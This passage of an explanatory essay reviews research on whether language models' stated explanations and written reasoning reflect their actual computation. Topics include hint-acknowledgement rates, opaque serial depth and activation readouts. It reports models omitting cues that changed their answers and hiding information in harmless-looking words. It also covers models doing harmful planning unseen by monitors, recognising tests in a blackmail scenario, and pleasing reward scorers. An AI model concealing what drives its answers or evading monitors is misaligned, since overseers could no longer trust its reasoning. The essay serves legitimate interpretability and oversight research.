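A person might also explain carrying to a child after adding the numbers in another way, for instance by working out 36 + 60 = 96 and subtracting 1. But that person could probably report the 96 if asked, because they briefly had it in mind. The model wrote nothing between the question and the answer, so the text contained no intermediate step for it to read back.

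### Cues that change a model's answer

The addition case required detailed tracing of a single sum, but researchers can study explanations on a much larger scale by adding a cue to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this method back to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who added biasing features to their prompts in 2023. In some prompts, the positions of the answers to the example questions followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern, much as the people who chose the stockings on the right did not mention position.

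Those models were not specially trained to reason. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two that were, using multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. On average, reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it. In a separate test, models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

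Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of the six:

12 models × 498 questions × 7 versions = 41,832 runs

The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29 per cent of the runs with a hint. The rate at which models acknowledged this ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 per cent) and to someone's opinion (53.9 per cent).

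These rates are less precise than they look because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

Young also searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young infers that models recognise a hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. The gap does show that the models could usually put the hint into words. But a model can mention a hint in its reasoning and then dismiss it, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so many of these cases may be simple omissions. They come closer to rationalisation,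 or to lying, when the answer gives another reason instead of the hint.

The kind of hint also matters. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. A model with no access to the influence of hints could hardly produce such a difference. Perhaps it mentions a misleading hint because it has to argue against it, and has no such reason to mention a helpful one.

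*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) places the cue in the model's reasoning by inserting a fragment that tells the model to leave an expected item out of its answer and gives a justification. If Einstein would be an obvious answer, the fragment may claim that pseudoscientific groups have misused his name, or that the model hates humans. The paper reports that such fragments change the answers but that the models do not acknowledge this. The extreme version is an odd test, because the model did not write that it hates humans and may have good reason to disown the statement. The milder version is more informative, because the model has no similar reason to avoid repeating the justification.

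All these cues are simple enough for a model to use without working anything out. When METR's clues required long calculations, the models almost always wrote the calculations down. Cue experiments are therefore weak evidence about reasoning that a model can only do by writing it out.

### Rerunning a model instead of comparing groups

Nisbett and Wilson had to compare one group of students with another, because nobody can make a student forget "ocean–moon" and answer again. That is why they couldn't say which students the words had influenced. Researchers can give a model the same question with and without the cue, and the model keeps no memory of the other run. If p₀ is the probability of the cued answer without the cue and p₁ its probability with the cue, and the cue only ever makes this answer more likely, then

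share of cued answers due to the cue = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For the word pairs, this share was a half. Young set the temperature to 0, so each probability should be either 0 or 1. If the answer changes from B to the hinted C, the probability of C is 0 without the hint (p₀) and 1 with it (p₁). The share is then 1, so the hint made the difference in that case. At temperature 1, the probabilities might be 0.10 and 0.20, and researchers would be no better able than Nisbett and Wilson to tell whether the cue had caused any one answer. But they could estimate the share for each question by running it many times.

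Rerunning a prompt with and without a hint can mislead, because any extra sentence may change the answer, whatever it says. Some changes attributed to a hint may therefore have little to do with what it suggested. A neutral sentence of similar length would be a useful control. Even a perfect comparison can show only that the hint affected the answer, not how the model used it.

The nearest human equivalents are choice blindness, which exposes a single false explanation, and the 100 choices from which Morris and colleagues estimated each person's weights. Both took considerable ingenuity to get information about individuals that takes almost no effort to get about a model.

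### Whether a model predicts itself better than others do

The observer test can also be used on models. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of that Llama model's behaviour. They asked both to predict, without writing any reasoning, how the Llama model would respond to new prompts. In one example, the prompt asks for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, and the models must predict the second letter of the Llama model's response. If it would say Togo, the correct prediction is "o".

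The Llama model predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. Other pairs of models showed the same pattern. Binder and colleagues then trained a model further to change its behaviour, without giving it any new information about itself, and its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour. So the model wasn't just repeating memorised facts about its old behaviour.

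This ability is limited. Before the special training, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 32.6 per cent of the time, about as often as it would have by always guessing the most common answer. The training raised this to 49.4 per cent. Models could not predict properties of long responses such as stories. The training also did not help models with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

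Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, repeated the comparison without any special training. They used four tasks, including predicting a particular word of a response and recognising which of several similar questions had produced it. On average, models again predicted themselves better than other models did. The difference was small, but would arise by chance about one time in fifty. Self-prediction averaged 64.2 per cent over the four tasks, and five of the ten models listed beside it scored higher.

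Song and colleagues (2025) dispute that such results show special access. GPT-4o differs from Llama in many ways, which may be why it predicts Llama's answers less well. Two similar models might predict each other's answers well without either having access to the other's computation. A fairer test would compare a model's predictions of its own answers with the predictions of a nearly identical model. If the model still predicted itself better, similarity could not explain its advantage.

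Even a real advantage might not involve much self-examination. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out "Togo" internally, by the same process it would use to answer, and then finds the second letter. In another result that fits this idea, Naphade and colleagues trained a small model to give arbitrary one-word answers to 500 questions. Learning to link each question to its answer was enough to make the model better at predicting what its first word would be, although they had never trained it on questions about itself.

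Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning in writing, what it would decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual decisions than its immediate answers were. The model may have had some access to its later decision, or being asked for a prediction may have made it consider the dilemma more broadly. The researchers suspect the second explanation because attention spread out in another model given the same task.

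Predicting an answer is also different from explaining it. A model can know that it would say Togo, and that the second letter is "o", without knowing anything about why it would choose Togo. Binder and colleagues asked models to predict their own behaviour, whereas Nisbett and Wilson asked people to explain the causes of theirs. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, come closer to the original question. They asked models to report the processes behind their choices, and conclude that models can describe quite complex ones. In a summary of this work, they note that earlier research had found that models could accurately report simpler facts, such as that training had made them inclined to take risks.

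### Common beliefs as the source of explanations

Nisbett and Wilson's theory is appealing as an account of models' explanations because models learn from an enormous record of people explaining themselves. The theory predicts that explanations will be right when the true cause is the usual one and wrong when it is not. The addition case fits well, since most people would say that adding 36 and 59 involves carrying. GPT-3.5's explanations of whom it would pick as a nurse also fit, since they left out gender and gave reasons any employer might give.

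Guessing at plausible causes explains the cue experiments less well. Models that only guessed should rarely mention a hint hidden in metadata or a pattern of marks, but keywords related to the hints appeared in most of the reasoning texts that Young examined. In those cases, the information was evidently available to the models, and common beliefs can at most help explain why the final answers left it out. People may also leave out a reason they know and give one that sounds respectable.

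The theory is too sweeping as a general account of people, because Morris and colleagues' participants knew more about their choices than well-paid observers could work out. It is more convincing when people have no memory of the real cause. They don't notice the gap, and a plausible reason comes to mind as easily as a remembered one. A model is in much the same position when asked about a computation that left no trace it can access, and training on fluent human explanations probably makes it less likely to answer that it doesn't know.

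An explanation drawn from common beliefs can still be useful when the cause is ordinary, but it will fail when something unusual decided the answer. To find out how much a model's explanations add, researchers could combine the observer test with the measure that Matton and colleagues developed. They would show a second model the nursing question and the first model's choice, and ask it which factors had affected that choice. If the second model's guesses matched the measured effects of age, skills and gender as closely as the first model's explanations did, those explanations would add nothing to what an outsider could supply.

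## Written reasoning that feeds back into the computation

An explanation that someone gives after making a choice comes too late to affect it, but a model writes its chain of thought before its answer and uses it as input when producing the answer. This feedback is the largest departure from Levelt's theory, in which words are the output of speaking and speakers attend to their own words mainly to check them. A chain of thought also serves as working memory, where the model stores results that it uses later.

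People use pencil and paper in a similar way. Someone adding up thirty prices writes down a digit for each column and carries another to the next. The carried digit is part of the calculation rather than a description of it, so if somebody changed it from a 4 to a 7, the total would be wrong. Without paper, a person might repeat "three hundred and forty" in inner speech while working out 17 × 4. Both writing and inner speech keep a result available. Writing can also show an onlooker how far the calculation has got, but it may be useful for the calculation without being informative to the onlooker. For example, a shopkeeper can correctly add up prices written in a private code that customers can't read.

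### Two routes from one token to the next

A transformer passes information from one position to later ones by two routes. One is the sampled token, which enters the first layer at the next position. The other is the key-value cache, which gives each layer the keys and values it computed at earlier positions.

The cache carries far more information than a written token. In the earlier example, it held 65,536 numbers per token, whereas a choice among 150,000 possible tokens can convey only about 17 bits, as much as 17 coin tosses. But the cache can't deliver a result to every layer. Suppose layer 50 works out "340" at one position. At the next position, only layers 51 and above can read that result from the cache, because the keys and values that layers 1 to 50 read were computed before layer 50 produced it. If a further calculation with 340 takes many layers, the number has to be available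 near the bottom of the network, and the model can only get it there by writing it.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, base their case for reading models' reasoning partly on this fact. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, picture the model's computation as a grid, with layers running upwards and positions running to the right. A path that avoids the written text can go up or right, but never down. Moving right adds no layers, so a hundred meaningless filler tokens would let the model do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer chain of them.

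### How many tokens a long calculation needs

Suppose a calculation has 200 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. The model has 60 layers and can do one step per layer. Since 200 / 60 is about 3.3, it needs four passes through the network:

pass 1: steps 1 to 60, then a token
pass 2: steps 61 to 120, then a token
pass 3: steps 121 to 180, then a token
pass 4: steps 181 to 200, then the answer

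Each of the first three passes has to end in a token that carries its result to the next pass, so the model must write at least three intermediate tokens. For n dependent steps and L layers, the minimum number of intermediate tokens is n / L, rounded up, minus one.

A real model would probably write many more tokens. The example assumes that every layer is available for the problem and that one token can hold everything the next pass needs. One token may be enough for a small number but not for a long list.

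But a task with 200 operations may not have 200 dependent steps. You can sum 200 numbers by adding them in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs, and so on. This takes eight rounds, which is enough for up to 256 numbers. A long sum feels sequential to us because we add the numbers one by one, but a transformer can add many pairs at the same time. The minimum therefore depends on the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

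Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a model's opaque serial depth as the longest chain of simple operations it can perform between one readable token and the next. Most of these operations combine just two numbers. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate an upper limit that depends on the length of the text, T:

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

With the longest text the model accepts, 131,072 tokens, the second term is 340, so even a text of that length adds only about 3 per cent to the depth.

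The formula also shows that "one step per layer" is a simplification. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for ordinary transformers, in which d is the length of the residual stream's vector:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ T + 17)

With 60 layers, a vector of 8,192 numbers and 131,072 tokens, this comes to 5,160 simple operations, or 86 per layer. Researchers have to find out by experiment how many steps of a real problem a model can fit into those operations.

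Some recent models run the same block of layers several times before producing a token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these looped transformers. If the model in the example ran all its layers three times, it could do 180 steps per pass and would need only one intermediate token. In September 2026, Kahn reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of its Astra model (*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka points out in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that looping adds hidden computation just as extra layers would, and doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. If looping is Astra's only change, the depth argument still applies to it, with a somewhat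 larger L.

*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes an exception in looped models that save memory by letting late loops overwrite the keys and values stored by early ones. The early loops at the next position then read those late results, so information passes from late loops to early ones without going through a word, and the hidden depth grows with the length of the text. It is unclear from Pachocki's statement whether Astra stores its results this way. The post also reports a test in which OpenAI's models did long chains of arithmetic without written reasoning, and Astra managed roughly three times as many steps as the next best model. Greater depth could explain this, but some of the lead may come from shortcuts, which Astra had used on an earlier version of the test.

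### Words that are needed but mean something else

The depth argument shows that some information has to pass through the text, but not that a reader would recognise it. The three tokens in the example could be partial results, but they could also be "so", "now" and "then", if the model encoded the result in its choice among harmless words. Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly use words with their normal meanings, because the models learned from human text. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that transformers can in principle hide information in text undetectably, and they expect that training a model to do this would eventually work.

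A model can have a low depth by Sheffield and colleagues' measure and still write reasoning that nobody understands. They count a token as readable if the model first learned it from ordinary text, even if later training has made the model's reasoning hard to follow. They chose this rule so that developers can calculate a model's depth before training it.

The argument also covers very little of the text. If a calculation needs three intermediate tokens and the model writes three thousand, most of them may serve some other purpose or none. The argument explains why models must write out long reasoning, but not why they write out short reasoning too. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. A model with dozens of layers has room to work out 1 + (2 + 3) before it writes anything, so we can find out whether it does only by experiment.

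### When the answer is settled

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether models rely on their written reasoning by cutting it short and asking for the answer. If a model gave the same answer after half of its reasoning, the second half probably hadn't contributed to it. They also planted mistakes in the reasoning. Their results suggested that larger models' reasoning might be less faithful. The models they tested hadn't been trained to reason at length, as models now are, but researchers still use both methods.

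In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined early answers with two other methods on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a probe to predict, from the activations up to a given point, which of four options the model would finally choose. They also had another model read the text up to that point and judge which answer, if any, it had reached. If the probe can predict the answer long before the other model can, the model being tested has kept writing as though the question were open.

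One question was what people had meant by the term "New World Order". The probe was more than 90 per cent confident in option B before DeepSeek-R1 had written a word. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change.

Boppana and colleagues compared sets of questions by measuring the gap between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. A gap of zero means that both rose at the same rate.

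| | General knowledge questions, mostly easy | Graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the easy questions, the probe was accurate from the start and improved little, while the reader started out less accurate and improved more. On the hard ones, DeepSeek-R1's answer became predictable from the activations and from the text at about the same rate. Boppana and colleagues conclude that models reason genuinely when a question is hard and merely perform reasoning when it is easy. The results support this well for DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-OSS still had a considerable gap between the two rates on hard questions.

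The word "perform" may also suggest more than the evidence shows. The early answers agreed with the probe, so the model could already use the information to answer. It may have had no access to how settled its answer was, or may have had access without expressing it. Boppana and colleagues suggest a more mundane explanation, that training mainly rewards correct answers and does little to encourage brevity.

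*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for arithmetic. Given problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", the models wrote that B = 5, that A = 1 + 5 and that A = 6. The researchers trained probes to read the values of A and B at every layer and position. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe on the problem text read B correctly half of the time and A only 18 per cent of the time. Once the model was writing its working, the figures rose to 100 and 97 per cent, and each value usually became readable a few tokens before it appeared in the text. Eight other models showed the same pattern. When a problem included a variable that the answer didn't depend on, no probe could read its value reliably, so the models apparently didn't compute it.

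These probes could have missed something because they were simple classifiers that used one position at a time. In Boppana and colleagues' experiments, probes of that kind did hardly better than chance, while probes that combined many positions succeeded. But Kudo and colleagues also patched in activations from a different problem after the model had written its working. This changed the answer when they patched the working but not when they patched the original problem, so the model was using its working.

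This is good evidence that the models' answers depended causally on the written steps, but not that the models needed to write them. The prompt contained three worked examples that spelled out every step, so the models could leave each calculation until they wrote that step. Two dependent steps are also few for such a network. For example, Claude can identify the animal that spins webs and recall how many legs it has without writing anything in between.

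Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where reasoning stops making a difference. They interrupted three models' reasoning after every sentence, asked for an answer, and recorded the model's confidence in it. They kept only cases in which the reasoning had helped substantially. Confidence usually rose in one big jump. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence that produces the largest jump the commitment boundary. Depending on the set of questions, Gemma 4 reached this boundary after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. The boundary's position depended more on the model family than on how hard the questions were.

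Before the boundary, the models often held a different answer with some confidence and then dropped it. Reasoning with such a temporary answer was more than twice as long as reasoning without one (688 tokens against 306). After the boundary, the models kept hedging and rechecking, but this hardly ever changed the answer. Scalena and colleagues call these later steps epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it.

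To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning by up to 5 and asked for the answer again. These are the shares of answers that stayed the same:

| Numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward their conclusion, because the model could still read the earlier numbers when they changed the later ones. Even so, changing half of the later numbers altered more than a quarter of the answers, so the model does read that part of the text. Most of it is probably better described as redundant. Adding up prices a second time changes nothing if the total is the same, but it would have mattered if the first sum had been wrong.

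### How much a single step contributes

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to allow for redundancy when measuring the effect of individual steps. They changed the numbers in one step and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. They did this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

necessity = p(earlier steps intact, step intact) − p(earlier steps intact, step changed)

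sufficiency = p(earlier steps changed, step intact) − p(earlier steps changed, step changed)

score = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) / 2

In an invented example, a model works out 17 × 24 and then checks the result by a second method. With both the calculation and the check intact, the probability that it answers 408 is 0.98. Changing only the check lowers this to 0.97, because the first calculation is still there, so the check's necessity is 0.01. With the first calculation changed, the probability is 0.60 if the check is intact and 0.10 if it isn't, so the check's sufficiency is 0.50. The score is the average of the two, 0.255, whereas necessity alone would make the check look useless.

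Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On mathematics problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35 per cent for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lower-scoring half of its steps, which suggests that the small effects of those steps don't add up to a large one.

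They could also make a model use a step it had been ignoring. They subtracted the average activation on decorative steps from the average on influential ones and added the difference to the activations on an ignored step that contained an error. The error could then lead the model to the wrong answer. Whether a line of reasoning affects the answer therefore depends on its content and on the model's internal state, which a reader can't see.

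Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked whether a reader can at least guess which steps matter. They didn't change the text at all. They had small Qwen3 models continue from each point in their reasoning 50 times, and counted how often the models arrived at the original answer:

effect of a step = p(same answer, continuing after the step) − p(same answer, continuing from before it)

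In one geometry problem, the model wrote two remarks that look almost equally important on the page, but the probability of its final answer changed only after the second. It first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This time it found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52 to 94 per cent.

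Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the important steps in a piece of reasoning. The models did better than a simple baseline but much worse than the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training a model for the task helped a lot when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, but much less when it ended in a right one. So we can often understand every line of a model's reasoning without being able to tell which lines the model depended on.

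A low score means something different in each of these experiments. Suppose the step is "17 × 20 = 340", which is entirely routine but which the model goes on to use:

| What researchers do at each step | What would probably happen with "17 × 20 = 340" |
|---|---|
| Stop the model and ask for the answer (Boppana and colleagues, Scalena and colleagues) | Confidence rises if the model can finish the sum without writing any more |
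| Change the numbers (Zhao and colleagues) | The answer changes, unless another line gives the right result |
| Let the model continue freely (Du and colleagues) | Nothing changes, because the model would have written the step anyway |

The last row affects one of Du and colleagues' conclusions. When they switched on the smallest model's long reasoning mode, the share of responses with a high chance of success from the first step rose from 24 to 61 per cent. They infer that the problems were effectively solved before the response began. But the model reasoned at length in every continuation, so a high chance at the start shows only that it will reliably find the answer. It may need every line of its working to do so, just as a good pupil about to multiply 17 by 24 is very likely to get 408 but doesn't know the answer yet.

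### "Wait" and "aha"

Reasoning models often write things like "wait, let me check that again" or seem to have a sudden insight. These passages look like the clearest evidence of thinking in the text, but researchers disagree about them. In a summary of an earlier version of their work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues reported that 12 per cent of one Qwen model's self-checks and 21 per cent of a Nemotron model's had scores below 0.005. In some cases, after the researchers changed the earlier numbers, the model followed the mistakes and did not use a correct check that was in the text.

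Boppana and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They counted reconsiderations, backtracking and sudden realisations in DeepSeek-R1's responses to the easier questions. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe was at least 90 per cent confident in the final answer throughout. These responses contained 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. If the moments were only a mannerism, they should be about equally common in both groups.

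In their abstract, the researchers make the stronger claim that these reconsiderations occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. But the rates, 0.020 and 0.045, differ only about twofold, so many reconsiderations occurred where there was no sign of doubt. The researchers also couldn't tie them to particular shifts. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to the easier questions, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as elsewhere, but this wasn't true for the harder questions. In GPT-OSS, they tended to come before a shift. The pattern also depended on how many steps the researchers counted as "near" a shift.

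The two findings are compatible. Boppana and colleagues found that models write "wait" more often when the answer is unsettled, and Zhao and colleagues found that what follows sometimes doesn't affect the answer. Even by Zhao and colleagues' strict measure, most of the self-checks had some effect, though possibly a very small one. A model may well be uncertain, check its work, find nothing wrong and keep its answer. Du and colleagues' two remarks about the geometry problem show that a check with no effect and one that decides the answer can occur in the same piece of reasoning.

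When one of Levelt's speakers says "uh" and replaces a word, a listener can be fairly sure that something went wrong. "Wait" in a language model's written reasoning is a much weaker sign. It raises the chance that the model was uncertain, but readers would need to test the passage to know whether it changed anything.

### Tasks that require written reasoning

If a model can't do a task without writing, it should be hard for it to leave its reasoning out. In a 2025 experiment described by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues chose tasks that a model could do well only with a chain of thought, then looked for prompts that would let it succeed without a monitor noticing from the text what it was doing. The models struggled to do both. METR's result with complicated clues supports the same conclusion, since models almost never managed to use such a clue without writing out the steps.

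Other research supports the idea that models rely on written steps more when they need them. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models fill in a structured intermediate step before answering, then edited that step so that a different answer should follow. In one task, the models marked chemistry answers by ticking off a list of points and adding up the score. They were bad at guessing the mark without the list, and the strongest models usually changed the mark when the researchers changed the ticks. In another task, the models traced a short Python program line by line and gave its output. The largest model's output matched its own trace 74 per cent of the time, but it both matched that trace and followed an edited one only 16 per cent of the time. Presumably it could work out the output from the program, which it could still read.

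It is debatable whether that counts against the model, since the edited trace was wrong and the model's answer may have been right. But it means that a person who corrects a line of a model's working can't assume the answer will reflect the correction. The models followed edits that introduced errors more readily than edits that fixed them.

The argument from necessity has limits. A task may require some written reasoning without requiring every line, and Zhao and colleagues found many decorative steps even on very hard competition problems. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* found that the need for written reasoning depends on the model as well as the task, and that models don't always conceal a cue even when they could. Future models may not need writing for tasks that require it today. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate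 that multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 would double the length of the tasks a model can do without writing, although its author isn't very confident of the exact figure.

Korbak and colleagues warn that the text may contain only the innocent part of the reasoning, while the model does the rest in its activations. A model might need pages to plan a break-in to a computer system, but decide to go ahead with it without writing a word. Some harmful acts may require little reasoning at all. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that a model's need for written reasoning doesn't guarantee that monitoring it will work. Reasoning that a model needs to write is therefore more informative on average, and most informative about the steps that were too long to do without writing them out.

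All of this assumes that the model has to write words. In continuous latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of sampling a token. The vector can carry far more than 17 bits, and it takes late results straight back to the first layer. A 60-layer model could do the 200-step calculation in four passes without producing a word, and in a hundred passes it could do 6,000 steps. How much of this computation is hidden depends on whether anyone can read the vectors. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculated the effect of readability for a model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds, passing intermediate states from each round to the next. The model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people can't read those states, and 1.1 times if they can.

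## Checking a model's words against its intermediate states

Levelt had to infer a speaker's message from errors, pauses and corrections. With a model, researchers can test an account of the computation against the activations, but they still have to decide what a list of several thousand numbers means.

### How far brain recordings reach

The difference between models and people is smaller than it was in Levelt's day. *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans* (2024) reports recordings of individual neurons in awake patients as they spoke during brain surgery. The electrodes were in the left posterior middle frontal gyrus, a region that helps to plan words and build sentences. According to *Pandora's Box*, a short summary of this work, activity there encodes the speech sounds, syllables and meaningful parts of the words a person is about to say. In Levelt's theory, the formulator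 prepares all of these.

*Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words* (2026) is about a later step in speaking, the "articulatory buffer", which is thought to hold a planned sequence of speech movements. Earlier evidence for this buffer came partly from stroke patients and from slips of the tongue, such as "blushing crow" for "crushing blow", but it was too coarse to show how populations of neurons represent the plan.

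*Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* comes closer to content. It describes neurons in the same frontal region that respond to the meanings of words, but the patients were listening to words someone else had chosen. None of these three studies recorded a message before the speaker had words for it. Surgeons also decide where the electrodes can go, and no patient can say a sentence twice from exactly the same brain state. Researchers can now record much of the formulator's activity, but they still mostly have to infer the message it receives from the conceptualiser.

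### Turning an activation into sentences

A probe gives one piece of information about an activation, and the J-lens gives a list of words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a method that describes an activation in whole sentences. The method, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), consists of two altered copies of the model under study.

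One copy, the verbaliser, gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. At one point in the prompt, the researchers insert the activation where the input vector of a token would normally go. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages about it. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the passages, without seeing the activation or the original text, and produces a vector. Training reduces the distance between this vector and the original activation h:

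error = average of ‖h − rebuilt h‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to the best reconstructions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare the error with that of a system that always guesses the average activation:

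share of variance explained = 1 − error / error of always guessing the average

If guessing the average gave an error of 10 and the NLA gave an error of 3, the share of the error removed would be 0.7. This share reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

This objective does not require the passages to be readable, so the two networks could develop a code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. They also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from the style of these summaries. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the passages, shuffled them and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems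 to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### What the readouts revealed

Developers test models in invented scenarios, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In one scenario, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer in one run and wrote nothing about a test. But readouts of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

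To see how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the model as aware of the test if any readout mentioned a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 it never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16 per cent for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26 per cent for a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent in ordinary conversations.

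Rates like these depend on how many tokens the researchers read. As an invented example, if one readout in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

or nearly 5 per cent. The comparison with ordinary conversations is therefore more informative than any single rate. Awareness also rose and fell as expected when the researchers pushed the activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, and tended to fall when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic.

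Some findings were easier to confirm. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and references to Russian appeared in the readouts long before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. In another case, they rigged a calculator to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The readouts suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate analysis of its internal features supported this.

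The readouts also contain invented details. One readout for a passage about Korean history included the name of a chronicle that the passage didn't mention, and another readout included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in its source text. General themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. False claims didn't become less common with more training. Researchers can catch such errors by checking the text, but they have no similar record for checking claims about what the model was thinking.

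### A second formulator

A verbaliser also produces language when it writes a readout. It selects some of what the activation contains and finds words for it, much as a formulator puts a message into words. The readout can therefore have the same failures of access and expression that make a model's own explanations doubtful.

A readout can miss information because the verbaliser receives only one activation from one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a Claude model that had secretly learned to please the systems that score responses in training. Readouts from a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned those systems, but readouts from a layer two thirds of the way through didn't. In the blackmail scenario, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but even readouts from the tokens next to that remark showed no sign of the suspicion.

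Expression can fail because the verbaliser is a language model that has learned what texts usually say. If an activation indicates that the model being studied is processing a maths problem, the verbaliser can describe how people usually solve such problems, whether or not the model is using that method. This would be the kind of guess that Nisbett and Wilson thought people make about themselves.

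In July 2026, researchers tested whether readouts can recover steps that a model never writes. They gave open models competition maths problems and asked for the answer immediately. On the 123 easiest problems, Gemma 3 27B was right 45 times. Just before these correct answers, 76 per cent of the readouts contained at least a hint of a method that might have worked, but only 16 per cent resembled a chain of steps. Before the 78 wrong answers, 14 per cent contained such a hint and only one resembled a chain of steps. The researchers then had another model invent readouts from the problem statements alone. The best of ten invented readouts led to reconstructions as accurate as those from the real readout, so the hints may have been guesses about the problem. It is also possible that models of this size do little hidden reasoning for a readout to recover.

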